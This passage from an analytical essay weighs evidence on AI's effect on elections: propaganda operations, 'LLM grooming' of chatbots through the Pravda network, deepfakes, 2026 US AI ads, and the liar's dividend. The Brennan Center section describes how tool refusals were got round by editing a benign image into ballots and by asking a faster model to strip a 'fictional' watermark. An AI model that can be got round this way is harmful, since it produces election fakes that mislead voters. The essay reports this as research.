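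Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade, which worked well for the small Llama model. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers across many subjects over several years. That might have a larger effect than brief remarks about one policy, although Velez and colleagues point out that it would also give outsiders more chances to notice the slant.

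A chatbot has its best opportunity to change political views when users raise politics themselves, because it can then give a long answer full of facts without arousing suspicion. The Pew Research Center reported in October 2026 that 8% of US adults, about 21 million people, used chatbots for election information. But elections and voting accounted for only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Users asked for advice on how to vote in only about one conversation in 10,000.

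The two figures are compatible because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for work and asks it once about a ballot measure belongs to the 8% but hardly affects the 0.5%. Many of those 21 million people may only have wanted to know where to vote. People who discuss politics with a chatbot at length are probably more interested in politics than most, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

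## What AI-made propaganda has done in real campaigns and elections

The people in these experiments had agreed to listen, but real propagandists have to find an audience and rarely learn whether they persuaded anyone. News about AI in elections often fails to distinguish between how much material someone made, how many people saw it, and what effect it had. Researchers can often count the material. Platforms know a good deal about the audience but publish little of it, and hardly anyone has measured the effects.

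### Covert operations

DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, mostly copied stories from other outlets until September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite such stories with a political slant. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed US adults articles from before and after the change, and they found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

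So the operators got more output without losing quality, as Musser's cost calculation would predict. But the comparison has no control group, and war broke out in Gaza within weeks of the switch, which would have given any site about world politics more to write about. The survey also doesn't show how many people visited DCWeekly.

DCWeekly's best-known success came in late 2023, when it helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. Members of the US Congress repeated the story, which relied on forged documents and a video from an obscure YouTube channel. AI writing contributed little to this success, as the AI-written articles around the story mainly helped the site look like a working news outlet.

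In October 2026, OpenAI described two more recent operations whose accounts it had banned. It said Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them.

The other operation was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in real outlets. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, as saying the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which drew little attention.

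A small team could have written the hundred articles by hand. ChatGPT seems to have helped mostly by producing fluent prose and believable biographies, which persuaded a few editors to publish the articles. The articles then reached those editors' readers, whereas the comments on social media had no ready audience.

Both operations probably travelled further than the ones OpenAI had caught earlier. In May 2024, the company rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above two. But these are only the cases that one company found among its own users, so they leave out anyone running a free model. An official denial is evidence that a claim got noticed, but not that people believed it.

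### Propaganda written for chatbots

Another approach is to publish propaganda online so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Hardly anyone reads them, so some researchers suspect that they are meant to be collected by the software that gathers text for chatbots. These researchers call the practice "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

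Grooming could work by getting the articles into a model's training data. It could also work when a chatbot finds one of the articles in a web search and repeats it. The second route is quicker and only requires a search engine to rank the article highly.

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Later in 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the answers from four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation. They also found that 8% of the answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed.

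The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard used claims it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its questions imitated a user who wanted help spreading them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites mostly where there is a "data void", a subject that reliable sources haven't covered. If a Russian site invents a secret laboratory in a small Armenian town, newspapers may never deny it, and a search will find only the false story. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* makes a similar point about human readers, that AI content could have more impact where few other messages circulate.

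If this is right, the millions of articles matter less than they seem to. A propagandist can't easily drown out coverage of a well-documented subject like US voting machines, but a dozen articles might be enough for an obscure one. This fits US tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute, in which six chatbots consistently refused to endorse well-known election conspiracy theories.

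Neither study counted how often real users ask chatbots about these claims, so neither shows how large the audience is. It may be small, since few people would ask about an invented laboratory unless they had heard of it elsewhere. A chatbot could still do harm by confirming the rumour to someone who was trying to check it.

### Elections from 2023 to 2025

Slovakia's election in September 2023 was the first that many people thought a deepfake had decided. Two days before the vote, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. Both said the clip was fake. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the clip harder to answer. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about 5 percentage points.

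The clip cannot explain why exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, although that error has been used as evidence that the clip changed the result. People answer exit polls after they vote, so their answers already included any effect the clip had. To reverse the result, the clip would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters directly from one party to the other in two days, and nobody knows how many people heard it. De Nadal and Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, thought that attention to the deepfake had obscured older causes, including widespread pro-Russian disinformation and low trust in institutions.

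Before the 2024 elections, many people expected many more such cases. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to PolitiFact. In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

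For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database featured a hired actor and used no AI.

This is good evidence that the best-known fakes of 2024 didn't depend on AI, but weaker evidence about AI's total contribution, because the database held only cases that journalists had noticed. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand videos would also be expensive. And the count doesn't measure how many people saw each item or what they did afterwards.

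The most important AI in Romania's annulled presidential election was probably TikTok's ranking algorithm. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election two weeks later and mentioned undisclosed use of AI among its reasons. Declassified intelligence documents described paid influencers and a network of about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts that had promoted him. The accounts seem to have exploited the algorithm with fairly ordinary videos.

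The TikTok campaign may explain some of Georgescu's rise, but the repeat election suggests that much of the discontent was already there, even if TikTok helped direct it towards him. When Romania voted again in May 2025 without Georgescu, George Simion, a nationalist who had his support, won 41% in the first round before losing the runoff. The annulment of the first election was itself a major political event, and the court didn't need to show how many votes the campaign had changed.

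In the last days of Ireland's October 2025 presidential election campaign, a fake video imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Like a false polling date, it could have kept supporters at home without changing their opinion of her. Connolly denied it, Meta took it down, and she won with 63% of the vote. Her margin was so large that the result would have looked much the same whether the video cost her two points or none.

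Dutch voters saw a less deceptive use of AI in the same month. Two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party had secretly run a Facebook page with AI-made images that showed the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans as a criminal. Wilders apologised after journalists revealed who ran it. Few viewers probably mistook the images for news photographs. They were meant to make Timmermans look contemptible. American campaigns used AI for much the same purpose a year later, on a far larger scale and mostly under their own names.

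### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, began counting AI ads in 2026. Its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already monitoring. They used estimates from AdImpact, an advertising data company, to work out how much sponsors had spent on showing each ad. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gives the totals for May and September, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the total for October.

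| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million | About $600,000 |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | About $490,000 |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | About $620,000 |

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The increase is so large partly because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000.

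Almost all of this money pays for airtime and online placement, so it is a far better measure of exposure than of the number of ads made, which was small. An AI ad may cost very little to make, but the average one in October had more than $600,000 spent on it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lets campaigns do without expensive distribution. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all political ad spending for the cycle at over $7 billion by late October, so the identified AI ads accounted for less than 3% of it.

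The researchers call their figures an undercount, since many uses of AI leave no visible trace. If a campaign uses AI to write a script or tidy up a background, probably nobody will notice. Deepfakes of opponents attract news coverage, so they are more likely to be counted.

The most quoted finding is the gap between the parties. In September, Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups were behind 80% of the identified ads and 83% of the spending, while pro-Democratic sponsors were behind 11% of the ads and 14% of the spending. Deck puts the Republican-affiliated share of the ads at 90% by the end. If Democrats mostly used AI in ways that don't show, the true gap in AI use was smaller. The gap in visible AI use meant to attract attention is probably real, because Democratic campaigns were openly attacking the practice.

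Most of the ads didn't tell viewers about the AI. In September, 69% of them, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a figure above 70% in October. The true share is likely higher, because ads without a disclaimer were harder for the researchers to find.

### The Talarico ads

The most prominent target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in February that candidates from both parties were using AI ads to mock opponents in the state's primaries. In June, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads about Talarico within several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher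 with a sign that reads "God is nonbinary".

Tuquero (2026) wrote in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that people had viewed the singing ad millions of times. The Washington Examiner reported in *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) that the group had paid a six-figure sum for the campaign. At the 5 cents per view that Chen and colleagues used for YouTube ads, $100,000 buys two million views. The group could therefore have bought millions of views, although news coverage and free sharing surely added some. The view count and the spending don't show how many viewers could vote in Texas.

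Almost all viewers must have known that Talarico didn't really sing the song, but a viewer can know the footage is fake and still think the policy is his. Talarico said in a later ad that he doesn't support "sex change surgeries for kids". A disclaimer about AI would not correct that mistake, because it concerns only the footage. An ad's emotional impact can also persist after viewers recognise it as synthetic, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

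Other ads mixed true and false differently. The Express Tribune (2026) described an early deepfake that used fabricated footage of a candidate speaking real words from the candidate's own old posts, with a label that was easy to miss. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, took an unnecessary risk with this sort of material. She told Axios that he would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own, since people on both the left and the right distrust AI.

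Talarico tried to use that distrust. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which he walks through a warehouse full of televisions showing the attacks on him and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is bad enough. Another ad included the line "Made by humans, not AI". The attacks made these replies possible, so the replies are part of the AI ads' effects.

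In the earlier race for mayor of Los Angeles, Spencer Pratt relied heavily on AI videos and lost. Washington Monthly (2026) suspected that the videos made voters suspicious, but acknowledged that one campaign is too little evidence for a general conclusion. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* offers the admittedly speculative explanation that such videos appeal mainly to online influencers who already support the candidate. The videos might then bring in donations and followers from all over the country without winning votes in the city, which could give a campaign good reason to keep making them.

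### What chatbots would make

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how easily someone without a campaign's resources could make a fake. In its text tests, researchers took false claims from the profiles and social media posts of people who deny election results, and put them to six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. None endorsed the claims, even when the researchers pressed them, but they did make small factual errors. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

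Every tool the researchers tested for making pictures, video or audio produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. The researchers then asked the chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had made themselves.

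Some refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it produced an image with ordinary mail instead. They uploaded the image to Gemini and asked it to change the mail to ballots, which it did. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, but a faster version removed the watermark on request.

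Ahmed, who worked on the study, reported that a second round of tests in October had mixed results. ChatGPT now answered requests for images of election fraud with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed the gap between its fast and slow versions. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, after refusing the same request in April.

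The study is strong evidence that cheap, popular tools can produce election fakes. It doesn't show that many people asked for them or that any circulated. If the tools were this permissive all year and few damaging fakes spread, the difficulty of making a fake can't have been what stopped people, as sceptics have argued since 2023.

Chatbots may have accidentally misinformed more people than AI-made propaganda did. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), a post-election review, describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that most chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92% to 95% of the time. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. About 21 million American adults used chatbots for election information. If each had asked one such question, between 1 and 1.7 million of them would have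 received a wrong answer at those accuracy rates. Many of the errors would have been harmless, but a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting.

### Whether the ads changed votes

In late November, NPR reported that the AI ads had not swayed voters. The election results are consistent with this. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted, as Jared Holt noted in Open Measures' *After the Vote*, even though Republicans had paid for most of the AI ads.

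Election results alone can't show whether deepfake ads helped or hurt a candidate. Suppose a Republican candidate finishes with 46% of the vote after a campaign full of deepfakes. The ads helped if the candidate would have won 45% without them and hurt if the figure would have been 47%, but the vote without the ads is unknown. The Republicans were also the president's party, which usually loses seats in midterm elections regardless of its ads.

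The amount spent on AI ads can be a misleading guide to their effect. Campaigns often take more risks when they are behind, so a losing campaign that used AI heavily could have done so because it was already losing. Without AI, most of the $187 million would presumably have gone to conventional attack ads, so the effect of using AI is the difference between what these ads did and what conventional ads with the same airtime would have done. That difference may be close to zero even if both kinds of ad work.

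The polling error is slightly better evidence, because polls taken during the campaign should reflect the national mood. If AI ads backfired late in the campaign, Republicans should have fallen short of their polls by more in races with many such ads than in races with few. But suppose there were 20 races with heavy AI advertising and 200 with little, and that polls in a single race are typically off by 5 points in either direction, on top of any national error. The comparison would then have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it could not reliably detect a one-point effect, which would be enough to decide several close races.

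The false claims that spread most visibly around election day had little to do with these ads. Open Measures, which monitors social media, saw thousands of accounts suggest that reported power cuts and voting machine faults were deliberate. After the results came in, many of the same accounts called the vote totals statistically impossible. The rumours faded quickly once President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts that cast doubt on the voting machines, but these drew little attention. In this case, what one politician said seems to have mattered more than how much content was available.

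### What data would reveal an effect

Researchers can't look up how any one person voted because ballots are secret. To estimate how propaganda affected votes, they need to know who saw it and have an otherwise similar comparison group. They mostly have neither for the 2026 ads, because platforms keep the viewing records and sponsors chose where to show the ads.

Campaigns could solve the second problem with an experiment. A sponsor could make two versions of the same attack, one with AI footage and one without, and show each in a random half of 2,000 voting precincts. Researchers could then compare the official results instead of running a survey. If past elections let them predict each precinct's result to within about 3 points, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 points. The ads would have to run by post or online, since television signals cross precinct boundaries.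 It would be hard to persuade a campaign to run the ad it suspects is worse in half of its territory just before an election.

Turnout is easier to study than choice of candidate, because American states keep records of who voted. A platform could withhold a campaign's ads from a random group of users and let researchers compare how many people in each group voted. This would be especially useful for studying messages meant to discourage voting.

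Nobody can ethically run an experiment with a foreign influence operation, but records of who saw its posts would still help a great deal. In a 2023 study, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues linked a survey of US Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of them were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The same method would work for AI-written posts if investigators could identify the accounts, but Twitter, now X, has since ended the free data access that made such research affordable.

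## Does AI make people distrust true information?

Even if the AI ads of 2026 changed few votes, they may have made voters less willing to believe true information. This harm is different from believing fakes and from losing trust in institutions such as newspapers and courts.

People can believe fakes. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study of 632 people, in which deepfake videos about a fictional ballot initiative were as persuasive as real ones. A fake can also hurt someone even when nobody believes it. In May 2026, PsyPost described a study of American and Dutch viewers whose opinion of politicians fell after they watched deepfakes, even when they realised the videos weren't real. Fact-checks made the videos less believable but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded within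 a week, however.

Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, quotes Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School. Persily thinks the main harm from AI-made media is that it lets bad actors dismiss real material as another deepfake.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019) named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* and expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes. They also described a doctored image from 2018 that was fairly easy to refute. It showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. Journalists could quickly point to the original, in which she was tearing up a shooting target, because it was already in circulation. A politician caught on a single secret recording can more easily falsely call it fake, since nobody has another version to compare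 it with.

How much a denial should count depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 1,000 damaging clips of politicians appear, and 999 are genuine. Half of the guilty politicians call their clip a fake, and so does the one innocent politician. That makes about 500 denials, only one of them honest, so a clip that its subject has denied is still about 99.8% likely to be real. If only 800 of the clips are genuine, 400 guilty politicians and 200 innocent ones issue denials, and the figure falls to 400 in 600, or about 67%. In general,

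chance that a denied clip is real = (g × d) ÷ (g × d + 1 − g),

where g is the share of clips that are genuine and d is the share of guilty politicians who deny. The formula assumes that innocent politicians always deny.

The liar's dividend is partly self-limiting. If every guilty politician called real clips fake, a denial would carry no information, and a denied clip in the second case would be 80% likely to be real, the same as before the denial.

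But voters have to guess what share of damaging clips are fake. If the real figure is one in a thousand, a denied clip has a 99.8% chance of being real. A voter who thinks the figure is a fifth will put that chance at 67%. News stories about deepfakes can raise voters' estimates much faster than forgers can raise the real share.

*Misinformation reloaded* objects that none of this depends on AI. By 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a real recording of him making crude remarks about women. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that whether such excuses work depends mostly on partisanship and how much people already trust the person making them.

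### False denials in experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments for *The Liar's Dividend* with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented statement dismissing the story as false, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. The researchers then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

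When the scandal was reported in text, the false denials increased support for the politician, on average by 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Support rose even among people from the other party.

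Denials worked much less well against video. They had no detectable effect in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong, and more participants had heard of deepfakes than in 2021. The clearest evidence that denials work therefore comes from written reports, although the idea came from worries about deepfakes.

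Politicians who call a true story misinformation may also gain little more support than those who simply deny it. Schiff and colleagues compared three responses to a scandal reported in text. Alleging misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and that 0.06 difference could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to deny scandals, so the 0.06 is the closest estimate of what alleging misinformation adds. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, but their experiment could not test this.

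It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no such drop. In one of them, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the small gain in support.

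All five experiments took place before ChatGPT and convincing video generators were in wide use, so video may since have lost some of its protection against false claims that it is fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested this in Germany in early 2024 (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

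This result seems to reverse the earlier one partly because the comparison was with an apology instead of silence. An apology confirms the allegation, so some of the 1.2 points must reflect the harm done by confessing. Believing that the clip was manipulated explained only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The clips were also unfamiliar to most participants, whereas half of the videos that Schiff and colleagues used were somewhat familiar to theirs. People are probably harder to convince that something is fake if they have seen it before.

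The answers from people who read the apology were more worrying. The researchers asked them whether the video was technically manipulated, on a scale from 1 (it wasn't) to 7 (it was), with 4 meaning undecided. For one of the two clips, the average answer was 4.1, so even after reading the politician's apology for what the clip showed, viewers were on average undecided about whether it was real.

People's faith in video also harms victims of forgery. Schiff and colleagues point out that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either. If voters ignore a guilty politician who calls a real video fake, they may also ignore an innocent one who correctly says a video is fake.

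### A quiz for newspaper readers

Neither group of researchers found that false denials directly lowered trust in the media compared with the main alternative they tested. But someone who sees many fakes over several years might still give up on the news. The best evidence on this comes from a study done with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when readers discover how hard AI images are to spot.

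In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which pictures AI had generated. The other showed similar pictures, all real, and asked which countries they came from.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every news source and platform that the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche* itself. On a scale with a maximum of 3, readers who took the other quiz rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.91 on average, and the AI quiz lowered this by only about 0.02. Trust in the tabloid *Bild* and in Instagram started far lower and fell by more than twice as much.

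People who took the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's website over the next three days. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain that people can trust a newspaper less and still read it more because they care about how reliable it is compared with the alternatives. Suppose a reader thinks that 98% of the photographs in the newspaper are genuine and 90% of those on social media. After the quiz, the reader lowers these guesses to 96% and 70%. The reader now trusts the newspaper less, but its lead over social media has grown from 8 to 26 percentage points, so a subscription is worth more than before.

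This is encouraging for good newspapers, but the evidence is mostly about people who already liked one. About 94% of the people who took the quizzes were subscribers. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers didn't change their habits. Someone who trusts no news outlet might respond to a quiz like this by becoming more cynical, instead of turning to a newspaper.

The effect on visits also faded. In results Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026, it had shrunk by more than half within about three weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern or trust. One quiz is a mild treatment compared with years of seeing fakes. The AI quiz was also much harder than the other one, so part of its effect could have come from the surprise of failing. However, readers who struggled with the other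 quiz behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

### How well people spot fakes

The quiz is also fairly recent evidence of how badly people detect AI images. Readers could answer left, right, both or neither for each pair, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. They were right 28% of the time, even though they knew they were looking for AI images. Of the roughly 8,500 people who took the AI quiz, about 200 got all three pairs right, compared with about 130 expected from guessing. Image generators have improved since early 2025, so most people would probably do no better now. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests also often failed to recognise generated images.

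Video doesn't seem to be much easier to judge. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people who watched a mixture of real and fake ones. When the researchers asked participants to pick the deepfake out of five videos, 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

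If people can't tell deepfakes from real media, a general warning about deepfakes mostly gives them a reason to doubt everything. Grohmann and colleagues cite research by Luo and others, and by van der Meer and others, in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible. In the Canadian experiment by Tulin and colleagues, information about generative AI likewise made news less believable. But in the study that PsyPost described, media literacy warnings had almost no effect, good or bad.

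Specific labels work better than general warnings, though some excess doubt remains. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* summarises an experiment in which participants watched real and deepfake videos of President Biden, each labelled as authentic or fake. Participants later had to recall which kind of video each statement came from. They were right about 93.8% of the deepfake statements but only 84.2% of the real ones. They misremembered real statements as fake about two and a half times as often as the reverse, even though the labels were correct. Labels that record a video's origin may therefore reduce this doubt without removing it.

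### When doubt is healthy

More doubt might be a good thing. If forgery is getting easier, people should be more suspicious of recordings than they were ten years ago, and someone who believes every video is easy to deceive. Whether a fall in belief is harmful therefore depends on whether people become better at telling true from false or merely more doubtful of everything.

One measure of this, often called discernment, is the share of true items people believe minus the share of false items they believe. In this invented example, two readers start out the same and then respond differently to a warning about deepfakes.

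| Reader | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reader before the warning | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Careful reader afterwards | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Doubtful reader afterwards | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

Both readers now believe far fewer falsehoods, so the warning would look equally successful for both in a study that measured only belief in fakes. But the doubtful reader is no better at telling true from false and just believes less overall.

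Even the careful reader may make more mistakes after the warning. Suppose 95 of every 100 items the reader sees are true. Before the warning, the reader wrongly rejects 19 true items and believes two false ones, for a total of 21 mistakes. Afterwards, the reader rejects 28.5 true items on average and believes half a false one, for a total of 29. The warning reduces total mistakes only if more than a quarter of items are false. Otherwise, it is worthwhile only if believing a false item does more harm than rejecting a true one, over six times as much in this example.

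That could be true of a forged recording released just before an election. It is less likely to be true of everyday news, because most people read mostly reliable sources and already tend to be too suspicious of true stories, as the sceptics' evidence showed.

By this standard, the detection experiments are discouraging. People whose accuracy is close to chance can't improve much by trying harder, so if they become more suspicious, they will doubt real and fake material alike. The German experiment is the best evidence for healthy doubt, because its readers responded by relying more on a good source. People who can't tell a real picture from a generated one may still have the more useful skill of telling a careful newspaper from an anonymous account.

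Others expect doubt to make people careless. In an article for Good Authority, the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick describe a spiral in which fakes create uncertainty, which turns into distrust and then cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. Sarah Kreps told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. This assumption protects them from fakes but also makes it very hard to convince them of true information.

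### Voters who say AI fooled them

Many American voters think they have already been fooled. Rafferty (2026), in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, reported the result of a Scripps News and Talker Research poll in October. (An earlier version of the story, *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, gave a slightly lower figure.)

A poll like this can't show how many people AI ads deceived. Voters know an ad fooled them only if they later found out, so anyone still fooled will answer no. Others may answer yes because they hesitated for a few seconds, or because they wrongly decided that a genuine ad was AI. Suppose AI ads deceived 60 of every 100 voters and 30 of those 60 found out, while another 13 wrongly thought an ad had deceived them. The poll would show 43%, the same as if the ads had deceived only 10 voters, all of whom found out,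 and 33 others wrongly thought they had been deceived.

Comparing the 2026 poll with earlier ones doesn't help much. MacKenzie's *Fifty-five percent of voters say they’ve seen AI misinformation this election* reports an October 2024 survey of 2,001 registered voters, but that question was about seeing AI misinformation, which is much more common than being fooled by it. The lower figure in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that voters had become harder to fool.

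A better study would show voters real and AI-generated ads from the campaign and ask them which were which. This would identify people who were wrong without knowing it and measure how often people rejected real ads as fake.

The Scripps poll is more useful as evidence of how voters see themselves. People who remember being fooled by a fake, whether or not they really were, have reason to think that fakes are common and that they can't spot them. A guilty politician's denial then sounds plausible. The poll therefore suggests that many voters could be open to the liar's dividend, but not that they have acted on such doubts.

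### Distrust that came before AI

Americans' trust in the news media was low long before chatbots were widely used. In Gallup's polls, the share with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23% to 33% of people who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Trust this low had little room to fall, which may be one reason false denials had no measurable effect on it. Schiff and colleagues also cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes.

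AI therefore can't have caused most of the decline. It could still be speeding it up, as Persily believes, but Gallup's figures show no obvious acceleration. Trust fell from 40% to 34% between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and from 34% to 28% over the following three years. Party politics and changes in the news business also affect national polls, which makes any effect of AI hard to isolate. The polls would also miss people who still trust their newspaper but have begun to doubt every recording they see online.

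Existing distrust may also make AI more harmful. Schiff and colleagues say it creates favorable conditions for the liar's dividend, because people who are unsure which sources to believe find a politician's denial more plausible.

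## Does AI increase polarisation?

Hostility between political camps, like distrust of the news, was growing in the United States long before chatbots appeared. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Social media feeds did not exist for much of that time. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this hostility, known as affective polarisation, fell in six of the 12 rich democracies they studied, including Germany and Sweden, where people use the same platforms as Americans.

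AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the long rise in polarisation. It could still be contributing, either through the algorithms that rank posts or through chatbots that agree with whatever their users think.

### How ranking could favour hostility

Most feeds put the posts that people are likeliest to engage with at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe. A simplified ranking with only two kinds would be

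score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply).

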